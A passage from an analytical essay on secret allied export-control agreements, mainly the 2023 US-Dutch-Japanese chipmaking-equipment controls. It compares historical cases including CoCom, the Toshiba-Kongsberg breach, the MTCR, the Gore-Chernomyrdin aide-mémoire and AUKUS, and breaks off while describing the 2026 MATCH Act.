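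By that standard, CoCom's members had one of the worst reasons, since they kept the committee informal partly to avoid open debates in their parliaments. The Dutch and Japanese had a better case in 2023, because they most likely wanted to avoid Chinese retaliation. That is closest to the fourth reason, although retaliation does more harm than criticism. Myrick's main conclusions compare the first two reasons with domestic criticism, so they are less helpful here.

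The experiment also suggests that governments, which usually have several reasons for secrecy at once, do best to mention only the acceptable ones. When Rutte said that the topic was too sensitive to discuss, Dutch voters could not check whether he was protecting information, the deal or himself.

Secrecy probably does governments little political harm. Most voters never think about export licences, whereas a survey prompts people to think about secrecy for a few minutes. Dutch or Japanese voters might also answer differently from Americans.

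### Whether a published rule is enough

The democratic objection to secret agreements is that people should be able to judge the decisions made in their name, and they can't judge an agreement they don't know about. This objection holds however voters feel about the secrecy. E-International Relations' *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem* adds the practical objections that secrecy can weaken public confidence in leaders and can lead negotiators to overestimate what they will be able to carry out once their opponents at home find out. People have often explained the failure of the 1993 Oslo accord this way.

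The essay proposes that diplomats considering a secret method ask how serious and likely the danger is, which lines they must not cross, whether other channels could work, and whether the method itself might make things worse. It rejects judging secrecy only by its results, because that would permit almost anything whenever a breakthrough seemed near. It also rejects banning secrecy outright, because that would rule out secret talks between enemies who need them in order to talk openly later.

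The chip talks do reasonably well on the question about other channels, since Russia could block any proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement. They do worse on the question about danger, which concerns the risk of military conflict between the parties, because the Netherlands was not going to use force over an export licence. The essay's test would probably allow secret talks with a hostile state more readily than with an ally. But talks between allies also do less damage if they fail, and the people they affect can usually challenge the result.

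Defenders of confidential coordination can argue that an export control differs from a secret treaty because companies can't obey a rule they haven't seen. The government eventually has to publish the rule, and parliament, companies and the press can then attack it. A minister who adopts a bad rule at Washington's request is still responsible for it. Cabinets also argue in private before they announce a policy, and few people think this makes the policy undemocratic.

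This reply works fairly well for the Dutch order of 2023. Anyone could read the order's technical limits and the government's estimate of its cost, and members of parliament asked about both China and the United States. But they could not tell from the order whether the government had also promised to refuse most licences for China, or whether a later parliament could relax the rule without breaking a promise to two other governments. If a member had proposed exempting one more ASML model, parliament would have debated it in public as a purely Dutch matter, even though the exemption might have broken such a promise.

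The reply fails completely for the EUV machine, because in 2019 the government let a licence lapse without publishing a rule or decision, which left nothing to scrutinise until reporters found out. Similarly, the public learned from ASML that the government had partly revoked one of the company's licences just before January 2024.

Sweden's arrangement with Washington raises a deeper problem for the reply, which assumes that voters need only judge the rule, whoever asked for it. Sweden's controls rested on a public law, but the government still gave up its commitment to CoCom's rules when a book was about to reveal the American connection. It evidently thought that its voters would care who had asked for the controls. Because those voters cared about neutrality, the American role was a large part of what they had to judge.

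Dutch voters may also care whether their government sets export controls under American pressure. In the 2024–25 session, a member of parliament asked how the government would stop ASML from becoming a pawn in America's economic struggle with China. The government replied, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, that the Netherlands decides on export controls independently. Voters can't assess that answer by reading the export rules, because the government could publish the same list whether or not it had given in to pressure.

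A government would not always lose support by acknowledging the link. CISTEC wanted Japan to be more open about its partners partly because it thought openness would help people understand why the measure was necessary. The fear of retaliation was a decent reason for silence in January 2023, when neither ally had written its rule. It was a much weaker reason by October, when both rules were in force. ASML's chief executive was by then describing the trilateral agreement to investors, and the Dutch government could have told voters at least as much.

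## Checking that partners keep a confidential agreement

Outsiders can't report a breach of terms they have never seen. Suppose the Dutch had privately promised Washington in 2023 to refuse most licences for China, and a year later licensed an immersion machine for a Chinese memory-chip maker. The sale would be legal, because the published rule only requires a licence. A reporter who traced the machine would find an ordinary licensed export. American officials would recognise the breach, but they could not complain publicly without revealing a promise that neither government had acknowledged.

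Partners to a confidential agreement have to check compliance themselves, and they may disagree about what counts as a breach. If one partner objected to a particular licence, a Dutch official could answer that the promise covered only "most licences". If the promise was oral, they would have no written wording to consult.

### Notices of refused licences

A customer who fails to get a machine in one country will usually try another. The simplest protection is for each government to tell the others whom it has turned down. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set out such a system, with stricter reporting for items members class as sensitive or very sensitive.

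| What a member reports | When | Does the report name the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals for ordinary dual-use items | Totals, twice a year | No |
| Refusals for sensitive items | One by one, within 60 days | Yes, along with any middlemen, the stated use and the reason for refusing |
| Licences granted for sensitive items | Totals, twice a year | No, only the country |
| Licences granted for ordinary items | No routine report | No |
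| A licence for a sensitive sale that another member refused in the past three years | Within 60 days of granting it | The rules don't specify |

A refusal binds only the government that made it, so the reporting system can expose undercutting but does little to prevent it. If Germany refuses to license a sensitive laser on 1 March, it has until 30 April to tell the other governments. Italy might license the same sale on 20 April without having heard of the refusal, and would then have until 19 June to report its approval, by which time the customer could have the laser.

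Governments can prevent more breaches if they consult each other before licensing a sale. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an authority that is about to approve a sale that another member state has refused must first consult that state. It can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other member states. CoCom's review of exceptions was stricter because any member could block a sale. The review also helped members check on each other, because they learned of a sale before the goods left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, points out that Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's proposed exports and do not review individual cases in advance.

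Wassenaar's members also have a great deal of discretion, even over how to treat the list. According to a footnote, Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list only as a reference list. France had the same reservation until 2009. A government can also avoid reporting a refusal by never formally refusing a licence. The Dutch government made no formal decision when it let ASML's EUV licence lapse in 2019, so it presumably had no refusal to report.

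The members treat everything they exchange, and their discussion and use of it, as privileged diplomatic communication. A government that quoted a refusal notice to embarrass a partner would itself be breaking the rules. Outsiders see only totals, and cannot tell from them whether the Dutch had turned down a particular Chinese chipmaker. The European Commission's *Komisjoni aruanne Euroopa Parlamendile ja nõukogule*, a report on dual-use exports, counts 487 refusals across the EU in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, against 18,549 individual licences.

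### Intelligence, paperwork and rival firms

Refusal notices depend on honest applications, so governments need other sources of information to catch dishonest ones. Wassenaar's members can tell each other about front companies, smuggling routes and weapons projects, including which technology a project still lacks. This is probably the most valuable information they could share and the hardest to share, because a detailed warning can reveal how a government got its information. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, found that geopolitical tension was already hindering intelligence sharing in the export control regimes in 2019. The Washington group adds that Russia has tended to use the exchanges to gather intelligence.

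CoCom relied more on paperwork. Raanan describes how a buyer in one member country had to give the seller in another a statement, certified by the buyer's government, promising not to re-export the goods without permission. The buyer's government therefore knew which goods to expect and could watch for them. This helped against a trader who ordered an American computer for Brussels and meant to send it on to Moscow, but not against a government that knowingly licensed the sale to Moscow.

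Officials can also visit the customer, either before they license a sale or afterwards to see whether the machine is where it should be. Lewis (1990), in *COCOM*, found that few members had formal procedures for either kind of check on exports within the West, or for cutting off known or suspected smugglers. Some governments also enforced the rules loosely for items they thought CoCom should never have listed. Checks in a rival's territory are harder still because they need the rival's permission.

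Companies may also detect violations by their competitors. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, OTA's 1979 report on CoCom, West German and French officials both said that companies watched their foreign rivals for illegal sales. Their motives were purely commercial, but a firm that loses an order has good reason to find out who won it. American executives believed that French, Japanese and West German competitors were cheating, often with help from their governments. OTA found that the executives' evidence was usually circumstantial or anecdotal, and thought the charges might well be unfounded.

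A rival firm can only report a breach of rules that it knows. Tokyo Electron could notice that a competitor had shipped a tool on Japan's published list without a licence. If another government had promised in confidence to restrict licences, the firm would need to know the terms of that promise to recognise a breach.

### Russia and the Wassenaar lists since 2022

Wassenaar members continued to update the control lists after Russia, which has a veto there, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They submitted 105 proposals that year and agreed on a range of changes, including new entries for submarine motors and supersonic flight technology, according to Brockmann's chapter *The multilateral export control regimes* in SIPRI's yearbook. Wassenaar also still published its annual public statement, because its chair issues it alone. Two other regimes that include Russia needed consensus for their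 statements and failed to get it.

The members could not agree on the most contested technologies. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology, according to Brockmann and Héau's chapter the following year, *The multilateral export control regimes*. The Dutch trade minister expected that Russia might also block a proposal based on Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment. But Brockmann thought several of the proposals on emerging technologies would have needed more time even without Russia's opposition, because the technology changes quickly and a badly drafted entry soon goes out of date.

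WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, reported that American and European officials had debated excluding Russia or continuing without it, an idea called "Wassenaar minus one". Russia has a veto, so it would apparently have to agree to its own expulsion.

The allies have stayed in Wassenaar while also adopting controls outside it. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, reports that the EU and a growing number of states have adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members had discussed but Russia had vetoed. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan now have largely harmonised but legally separate control systems for quantum technology, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). The EU's additions of November 2026 continue the pattern.

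The Wassenaar Arrangement's members can still reach consensus on uncontroversial changes. In December 2025 they dropped underwater vision and lighting systems from the list because they no longer saw any military significance in them, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The EU removed the same entries eleven months later. The statement reports that members were still exchanging information on transfers, but it does not mention the deadlock. The members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026.

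The workaround makes checking harder. Wassenaar's refusal notices cover items on the common list, so if Russia keeps an item off that list, members have no duty to report whom they refuse. They may report such refusals voluntarily, but the notices go to every member, including Russia. A Dutch official who wanted to warn Japan about a Chinese buyer of immersion machines would be unlikely to use a system that also informed Russia. The new national controls therefore need a separate channel for sharing refusals, and the governments that adopted them have said little in public about whether they have one.

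Another gap is that the notices apply only to exports to non-members. Russia is a member, so a government that refuses to license a sale to a Russian factory has no duty to tell the others through Wassenaar, even though many of them now worry about Russia more than any other destination.

### The Battle Act: publishing what allies sold

Detecting a breach is useful only if the partner expects some consequence. Under the US Battle Act of 1951, allies that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc faced the loss of American aid and an entry in a report that the State Department published every year.

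The first penalty, ending aid, was so severe that no president used it. The act let the president continue aid if there were unusual circumstances and stopping it would clearly damage American security, and presidents found that such circumstances existed. OTA explains that presidents could justify continuing aid by citing CoCom's approval of a sale as an exception. The fact that no ally lost aid therefore doesn't show that none sold embargoed goods.

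The second penalty, disclosure to Congress, was much milder but almost automatic. The annual report listed each determination to continue aid, including the goods, their value and where they went. OTA thought this might have deterred allies from selling goods that only the United States embargoed.

A mild penalty can deter more than a severe one if it is more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ally would lose 100 if its aid stopped and 3 if a report of its sale were published. If it sees a 2% chance of losing the aid and a 90% chance of publication, its expected loss is 2 from the threat to aid and 2.7 from the report. The threat to aid alone would not deter a sale that brought in 2.5, but the likely publication would.

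There is little evidence that the report deterred sales. OTA wrote only that it "possibly" did, and nobody can count the orders that allied firms turned down because of it. Some governments may not have minded appearing in the report. A European minister whose voters disliked the embargo could even have gained from an American complaint.

CoCom's lists and decisions were confidential, but the Battle Act was a public American law with its own list. The State Department could therefore report publicly that an ally had sold a machine it should not have sold under American law, without revealing what the ally had agreed to in Paris or accusing it of breaking a secret promise. An initiator that expects trouble with a confidential agreement could do the same by publishing its own standard and reporting on everyone's exports against it.

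### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, two companies deceived their own governments. Between 1980 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced machines for milling propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the computer equipment that ran them, according to Raanan.

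Neither company was likely to get a licence if it described its equipment accurately. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model that could control the cutting tool along two axes at once, when the most advanced machines it shipped could control nine. Kongsberg also misdescribed its equipment to Norwegian officials. Both governments processed the papers as routine, and CoCom never reviewed the sale because nobody had told it that a review was needed.

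The allies had a fair chance to resolve the Toshiba Machine case privately. In December 1985 a former employee of the Japanese trading company that had handled the sale wrote to CoCom about it. CoCom had no power to investigate, so the matter went back to Tokyo. The trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and the ministry accepted the denial. American officials raised the case again during 1986 but made little progress. The ministry was also responsible for promoting Japanese exports, and acknowledging a violation would have meant admitting that it had approved the sale itself.

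The story reached the American press in the spring of 1987, and within months Japanese police had arrested two Toshiba Machine executives. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned in July.

Much of the anger in Congress came from the belief that the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to find. A more precisely shaped propeller makes less noise, and the US Navy tracked submarines by listening for them. How much difference the machines made is still disputed. Soviet submarines began getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. An American spy ring had also been telling Moscow how easily the navy could hear Soviet submarines, which gave Soviet designers a reason to work on every source of noise. The machines probably helped make later propellers quieter, but they can't account for the whole improvement.

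In 1988, Congress passed three-year sanctions that barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling their products in the United States and their parent companies from selling to the US government. The law was retroactive and set similar penalties for future offenders. According to Lewis, a congressional panel set up in 1984 had wanted the president to be able to restrict imports from whole countries that knowingly passed on listed technology. Punishing companies strained the alliance less, though West Europeans still objected strongly to American penalties for acts outside the United States.

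Japan had already raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five in 1987, and Norway had passed a new export control law that December, but the Soviet Union kept the machines. Raanan took the episode as evidence that CoCom's members put heavy pressure on each other to enforce the rules. That is true of 1987, but for more than a year before that, the pressure had been private and had achieved very little.

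### Private pressure and publicity

Private pressure is most likely to work when the partner government wants to keep the agreement but has made a mistake or read the terms more loosely than the others. It can then revoke a licence or refuse the next one without admitting anything. American officials told OTA that governments had traditionally settled their problems over CoCom quietly and at a high level, and that the organisation worked surprisingly well. There is no way to check how often this succeeded, because breaches settled privately leave little trace. Failures end up in the newspapers, so the public record probably makes private pressure look less effective than it was.

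Checking failed in the Toshiba case because the Japanese ministry had more to lose by investigating than by accepting the company's word. Publicity reversed this, because once Congress was threatening Toshiba's American sales, inaction would have hurt Japan far more than an embarrassing admission.

The initiator doesn't always need the partner's help. When a Spanish company, Piher Semiconductores, re-exported $2.4 million of electronic equipment to Cuba and the Soviet Union, the United States fined it $1 million and stopped it from importing American goods. This works only where American law applies to the goods.

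The Toshiba case could be publicized because the companies had broken published national laws, which anyone could point out without mentioning what CoCom's members had promised each other. With the hypothetical Dutch licence, the Dutch would have broken only a secret promise. If Washington revealed the promise, the Dutch could deny it, China would have a new grievance against the Dutch, and Japan would wonder what Washington might reveal next. Realistically, Washington could either complain in private or publish a stricter rule of its own.

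Governments that negotiate in confidence have good reason to put as much of the agreement as they can into published national rules, which companies, reporters and courts can help to enforce. They should keep a promise secret only if they can check it themselves. Partners can check a promise to refuse licences if they also agree to tell each other about every licence they grant, including the buyer's name, before the goods ship. The Wassenaar Arrangement has never required such reports from its members.

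## Planning for disclosure: four other secret security arrangements

The chip-equipment deal of January 2023 reached the press within hours, so governments that negotiate in confidence need to plan how other people will find out. Four security arrangements outside the chip industry became public in different ways. In 1944 the United States and Britain began secretly buying up the world's uranium. In the 1980s seven governments agreed to restrict exports of missile technology. In 1995 Russia promised the United States that it would stop selling arms to Iran. In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines.

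| | Uranium, 1944 | Missile technology, 1987 | Arms for Iran, 1995 | AUKUS, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was kept in the dark | The Soviet Union and Congress | Customers and other suppliers | Most of Congress, about the written terms | France, and also China |
| Probable main reason | To deny the ore to rivals and avoid questions about money | To agree before customers could object | To protect the American assurance and Russia's sales list | To keep the French contract until a replacement was certain |
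| How long it stayed secret | Nearly three years from Congress | More than four years | More than five years | About six months |
| How it came out | Officials told a congressional committee | Joint announcement | Leak to a newspaper | Joint announcement |
| What followed | Britain had to accept worse terms | Membership grew from 7 to 35 | Russia withdrew | France recalled two ambassadors, but the agreement survived |

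### Uranium: keeping a secret from Congress

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill created the Combined Development Trust on 13 June 1944. An editors' note to a memorandum by David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes the Trust's main job as securing uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy, from outside the United States, Britain, the Dominions, India and Burma. The richest ore was in the Belgian Congo. On 26 September 1944 the Belgian foreign minister sent the American ambassador in London an agreed memorandum on both metals, with a covering letter (Spaak, 1944).

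General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, chaired the Trust and wanted to keep the ore from the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project transferred tens of millions of dollars to his personal bank account to avoid congressional oversight, and he paid for the purchases from that account.

After the war Groves reported, in a letter that the State Department later published, that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium from countries already producing it. But he also reported that Russia and Argentina had 65% of the large deposits of poorer ore that a government might mine in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. The Soviet Union was willing to ignore the cost, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949. A government that restricts exports of chipmaking machines takes a similar risk if its rival will pay almost anything to build its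 own machines.

Groves also asked the Anglo-American committee that directed the Trust to note that countries throughout the world were nationalising their uranium, according to minutes published by the State Department. The bombing of Hiroshima probably encouraged this by showing every government how valuable the ore was.

Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for Moscow, became one of the committee's secretaries early in 1947. The Truman administration told Congress's atomic energy committee about the wartime agreements that May. Soviet officials may therefore have read about the Trust's work before most American legislators knew the Trust existed.

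Keeping secrets from Congress hurt Britain more than the Soviet Union. In September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill "full collaboration" on atomic energy after the war, in a note quoted in a later State Department review. Few American officials knew of the promise, and after Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers because Tube Alloys, the British code name for the atomic project, sounded related to torpedo tubes. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped most of the collaboration. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that things would have been different if Congress had known about the promise.

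When senators found out, they objected that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb and was taking a share of the Congo ore. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 and let the United States have all the Congo ore for two years. British officials had already accepted a wartime policy under which all the Trust's ore went into American weapons and Britain kept no reserve, according to a record published by the State Department. The Trust continued under a new name, and the public could read its founding agreement in 1967.

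Through the Trust, two allies tried to keep something from a rival, which is also the aim of allied export controls. But the Trust was much easier to hide than a Dutch control on lithography machines, because a government can buy ore through a few officials and one or two mining companies, without publishing a rule that thousands of exporters have to follow. The British experience is still relevant because an ally may rely on a secret American promise that Congress, not knowing about it, makes impossible to keep.

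### Missile technology: agreeing first and announcing later

In November 1982 Ronald Reagan signed a secret directive, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982). He ordered officials to seek cooperation from other supplier countries by finding out what was available abroad and consulting them on what to restrict. American officials talked to Britain first. France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan soon joined the closed negotiations, according to *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994). The governments chose participants for being major suppliers, but did not invite the Soviet Union.

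In the blog post *MTCR* (2018), a former State Department official who worked on the talks recalled that the Pentagon wanted a strict treaty. The other governments refused because developing countries already resented the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would see another treaty as discriminatory. These governments were also resisting American pressure in CoCom and did not want a second forum for it. The Europeans also objected because they shipped rocket parts to each other for their joint space programme. The official wrongly remembers Reagan leaving office before the governments agreed, so his dates are unreliable. But the objections he describes fit the outcome, a set of non-binding guidelines that allowed for cooperation in space.

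The seven governments reached a consensus in March 1985 and agreed to start applying the controls before announcing them. Ozga reports that France held up the announcement by demanding American concessions on a treaty for a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France tested its bombs. Any partner whose consent is needed for an announcement can bargain over it, even after everyone has agreed on the policy.

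The controls had limited effect while they were secret, a period that GAO's *U.S. Efforts to Control the Transfer of Nuclear-Capable Missile Technology* (1990) describes as one of "limited implementation". GAO's earlier *Assessment of Commerce Department's Report on Missile Technology Controls* (1988) helps explain why. Until April 1987, the Commerce Department had no regulation that let it restrict certain equipment and technical data going to countries outside the Soviet bloc. American officials could agree to controls in private, but they had to publish a rule before applying them to these exports.

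The governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), a fact sheet with the guidelines attached, was embargoed until six that morning. The guidelines covered missiles that could carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and the parts and equipment for making them. All seven governments adopted the same text. The White House (1987) said this would keep any of them from gaining a commercial advantage. The guidelines did not name target countries.

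France, Italy and West Germany issued no formal statement about taking part. Their silence resembles that of the Dutch and Japanese in 2023, except that in 1987 the White House named all seven governments on the first day.

Publication made it easier to recruit others, since a government could read the guidelines before deciding whether to adopt them. Eighteen more governments had joined by the end of 1993, and membership had reached 35 by 2020, according to New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a paper from that year by an American official. Publication also gave the members a standard they could cite in public. Within months of publication, American and British officials accused an Italian company, SNIA, of breaking the guidelines by helping Argentina build a missile. The United States stopped selling technology to SNIA until Italy dealt with the complaint. According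 to GAO, the members reported refusing 42 licences, 29 of them American, in their first 29 months.

The governments never meant to publish everything. Nonproarchive's *Pages 97-99 from FCO 46-8067* (2023) summarises a British file from about 1989 that shows how the members divided up the countries they would approach next. Britain would talk to Norway and Sweden, West Germany to Austria and Finland, and Italy to Switzerland. The guidelines were public by then, but this plan was to remain classified. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the MTCR for many years, still called it "a secretive regime bound by strict confidentiality" in his foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995).

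The MTCR is the closest of the four cases to allied control of chipmaking equipment. A small group of suppliers negotiated in private, wrote the result into national rules and kept their later discussions confidential. But the decision to announce it was fairly easy, because the governments that disliked it, such as India and Brazil, could do much less to punish the suppliers than China can do to punish Japan or the Netherlands.

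### Russia's promise about Iran

In September 1994 Boris Yeltsin told Bill Clinton that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran. On 30 June 1995 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, settled the details in a signed aide-mémoire, a diplomatic note recording what two governments have agreed. Russia would finish deliveries under existing contracts by the end of 1999. It listed these deliveries in an annex so that it could not later pass off a new sale as an old one.

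In return, the United States supported Russia as a founding member of what became the Wassenaar Arrangement. It also said it was prepared to take "appropriate steps" to avoid penalties under American law for the listed sales, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001), the record of an October 2000 hearing.

The agreement's existence was never secret. The State Department issued a fact sheet, and one of its under secretaries described the deal at a Washington think tank twelve days after Gore signed it. A House committee also got a briefing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*. Officials withheld the text and the annex and did not brief the Senate committee.

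The New York Times published parts of the text on 13 October 2000, less than four weeks before the presidential election in which Gore was a candidate. Republican senators accused him of secretly promising to ignore a 1992 law he had co-sponsored, which required sanctions on countries that sold Iran "destabilizing numbers and types" of advanced conventional weapons. Senator Sam Brownback said he first heard of the agreement from the article, but he had described the promise to avoid sanctions at a hearing eight days before it appeared. An aide explained that Brownback had meant a written agreement.

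A second leak did more damage to the administration's defence. Officials told the Senate that the Pentagon and other agencies had reviewed the Russian sales in 1995 and found that none would trigger sanctions. But the Washington Times printed part of a letter that Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, had sent her Russian counterpart that January. She wrote that without the aide-mémoire, Russia's sales "would have been subject to sanctions". John Barker, a State Department official, testified that she had meant to deliver a stern warning and had left out the legal details.

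This is plausible, since Albright had a reason to exaggerate the danger when writing to the Russians. The administration also had a reason to play it down to Congress. While the letter was secret, senators could not compare the two accounts. A government that expects disclosure should give its partner and its legislature consistent accounts.

In another leaked letter, Chernomyrdin told Gore that information about Russia's nuclear trade with Iran was "not to be conveyed to third parties, including the U.S. Congress", the Arms Control Association reported. The letter made it harder for the administration to describe the secrecy as ordinary diplomatic practice.

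The State Department was also badly placed to answer, because the document remained classified after it leaked and Barker could not discuss the full text in open session. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the committee, defended the agreement without having seen it, quoting from a newspaper's photograph of one page. An agreed summary, ready for release, would have helped both of them. On 30 October the administration offered to show the documents only to congressional leaders, and Republicans refused. Two days later they failed to get the ten signatures they needed for a subpoena, according to the Acronym Institute.

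In early November Russia told Washington that it would leave the agreement on 1 December, and blamed the American publicity. A senior American official called this a "pretext", as Boese (2000) reported in *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran*. The evidence mostly supports the official. Russia had already missed the 1999 deadline, and the Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia had agreed to about $200 million of new sales to Iran between 1996 and 1999. Some Russian officials had wanted to leave for some time. The publicity probably explains the timing of Russia's withdrawal better than the decision to withdraw.

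The agreement may still have been worth having while it lasted. Biden pointed out that Moscow had signed $2.5 billion of arms deals with Iran between 1987 and 1990, more than ten times as much as in the later period. But Iran was also short of money in the 1990s, so American pressure was not the only cause of the drop.

Russia was a rival giving up sales it wanted to make, whereas an ally usually shares at least some of the initiator's concern, so it would probably be less eager to use a leak as an excuse to leave. The trouble with Congress applies more readily to allied controls. Under the reporting rules in force since 2023, the State Department would probably have had to send Congress a text like this one in a classified annex. Senators might still have disliked it, but they could not have said they learned of it from a newspaper.

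### AUKUS: an ally with a contract

In 2016 Australia chose a French company, now called Naval Group, to design twelve diesel-electric submarines. By 2021 the government estimated the cost at about A$90 billion and had begun to doubt that diesel submarines would be good enough. That March it reportedly approached Britain about nuclear-powered submarines, and then the United States, which had shared the technology only with Britain.

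The Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, discussed the idea with Joe Biden and Boris Johnson at the G7 summit in Cornwall on 12 June. Three days later he had dinner in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron. Morrison later said he had made clear that conventional submarines might not meet Australia's needs, but Macron denied that Morrison had told him the contract was ending. On 30 August, French and Australian ministers stressed the importance of the submarine programme in a joint statement.

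The three leaders announced AUKUS on 15 September, and France had only a few hours' notice. Jean-Yves Le Drian, the French foreign minister, called it "a stab in the back". France recalled its ambassadors from Canberra and, for the first time, Washington. The European Union postponed its next round of trade talks with Australia.

Australia had a practical reason for keeping quiet. If the American talks had failed after France found out, Australia might have ended up with no submarines. This reason became much weaker once the three governments had agreed and were preparing the announcement. They could have told Macron several days in advance, at some risk of a leak and a French campaign to stop the deal. Such a campaign would probably have failed, and the warning would have spared Macron some of the humiliation.

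The Australian government handled its own opposition slightly better. It briefed Labor's leaders the day before the announcement, and they supported the plan. Labor won the next election, in 2022, kept AUKUS, and paid Naval Group €555 million to settle the cancelled contract.

Relations with France recovered unevenly. A week after the announcement, Biden and Macron said in a joint statement that "open consultations among allies" would have helped, and the French ambassador soon returned to Washington. In October Biden called the handling "clumsy" and said he had thought France already knew, which suggests that nobody had clearly taken responsibility for telling Paris. Macron was less forgiving towards Morrison. He told reporters "I don't think, I know" when they asked whether he thought Morrison had lied to him.

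An export control denies technology to a rival, but AUKUS shares it among its members, so the three governments did not need France to comply with anything. If they had, the breach with France would have harmed them much more. Suppose the United States and the Netherlands secretly agreed to stop selling some lithography machines, and Germany learned of it from the news. German companies make the lenses and some of the lasers in ASML's machines. The German government would have good reason to be angry, and Washington might need its help with the next control.

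### Planned announcements and leaks

A planned announcement lets governments agree on what to say and publish the supporting text. When a document leaks, opponents can choose which sentences the public sees first. The MTCR's members benefited from choosing the date of their announcement, which the Clinton administration could not do in October 2000.

But the AUKUS announcement was also planned, and it caused a worse diplomatic quarrel than the Russian leak did. France objected to learning of the plan late, since it had a contract with Australia and could reasonably expect to be told about a competing plan. In the Russian case, senators believed that the law entitled them to see agreements with foreign governments. India had no comparable reason to expect the missile suppliers to inform it in 1987, nor did China have one to expect it of Australia in 2021, though both objected to the policies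 themselves. Rivals expect other governments to hide things from them, so secrecy alone rarely gives them a new grievance.

Whether each arrangement survived probably depended less on how it was disclosed than on whether its members still wanted it. The three AUKUS governments wanted the submarines enough to put up with French anger. Russia already had reasons to leave its agreement. The United States and Britain still needed uranium in 1947, so they renegotiated instead of breaking up the Trust. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a leak from the effect of these interests, particularly since only one arrangement was revealed by a leak to the press.

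### The arrangements that nobody knows about

Any comparison of this kind leaves out arrangements that are still secret and ones that governments abandoned before outsiders heard of them. These gaps bias it in opposite directions. Suppose governments had made 100 secret arrangements. Fifty are still secret and working, governments quietly dropped twenty and announced another twenty, and ten leaked. A historian who could see only the thirty public ones would find that a third of them had leaked, when the real share is a tenth. The historian would also miss the twenty that failed quietly, and might conclude that secret arrangements rarely collapse unless someone exposes them.

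Planned announcements also look better than they should, because governments announce talks that succeed. If another group of seven governments negotiated for four years in the 1980s without agreeing on controls for some other technology, they had no reason to issue a fact sheet.

Access to records is uneven even for known cases. The uranium papers are open because they are old. Most of the records researchers have requested on the Gore-Chernomyrdin agreement are still closed for national security reasons, according to the Clinton Library's *Russian American Aide Memoire*. Journalists and senators have therefore shaped much of what is known about it, and they were mainly interested in whether Gore had broken the law.

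The public may see little of an allied arrangement on export controls, as a British example shows. In November 1984 a minister announced that Britain and the United States had made arrangements about American export controls. A year later Paddy Ashdown, a member of parliament, asked whether they were in writing. The answer, in Hansard (1985), was that the two governments had confirmed them in "a confidential exchange". The arrangements were mostly procedural and were meant to prevent major disputes through consultation. The public answer would look the same whether they kept quarrels out of the newspapers or failed, and officials perhaps stopped using them.

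Historians can reduce this problem by starting from government files instead of famous scandals. Archives usually open files by age, whether or not they caused controversy. A researcher could take all the surviving export-control files from one ministry for a given year, list every confidential arrangement in them, and find out what happened to each. The list could miss arrangements because officials withheld some papers and never wrote others, but it would include arrangements that worked quietly and ones that came to nothing.

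## Using public deadlines and threats: the MATCH Act of 2026

Since 2024 American officials have pressed the Dutch, mostly in private, to stop ASML from servicing machines in Chinese factories. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed setting a public deadline instead. Their bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give allied governments a fixed number of days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to machines made by that ally's companies. Sterling noted for Reuters that presidents, not Congress, had led the earlier rounds of restrictions.

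### How the bill works

The two most complete public texts are the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), dated 13 April, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewrite for a House committee a week later. They follow the same steps but differ in important details.

Officials first list the equipment that China and a few other "countries of concern" can't replace with their own production. Under the Senate text, a type of machine stays off the list only if those countries make enough to meet 75% of their own demand and chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use their versions. If buyers in those countries want 100 etching machines a year and Chinese firms can make 60, for example, etching machines go on the list, however good the Chinese version is. Every DUV immersion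 machine goes on the list regardless of these tests.

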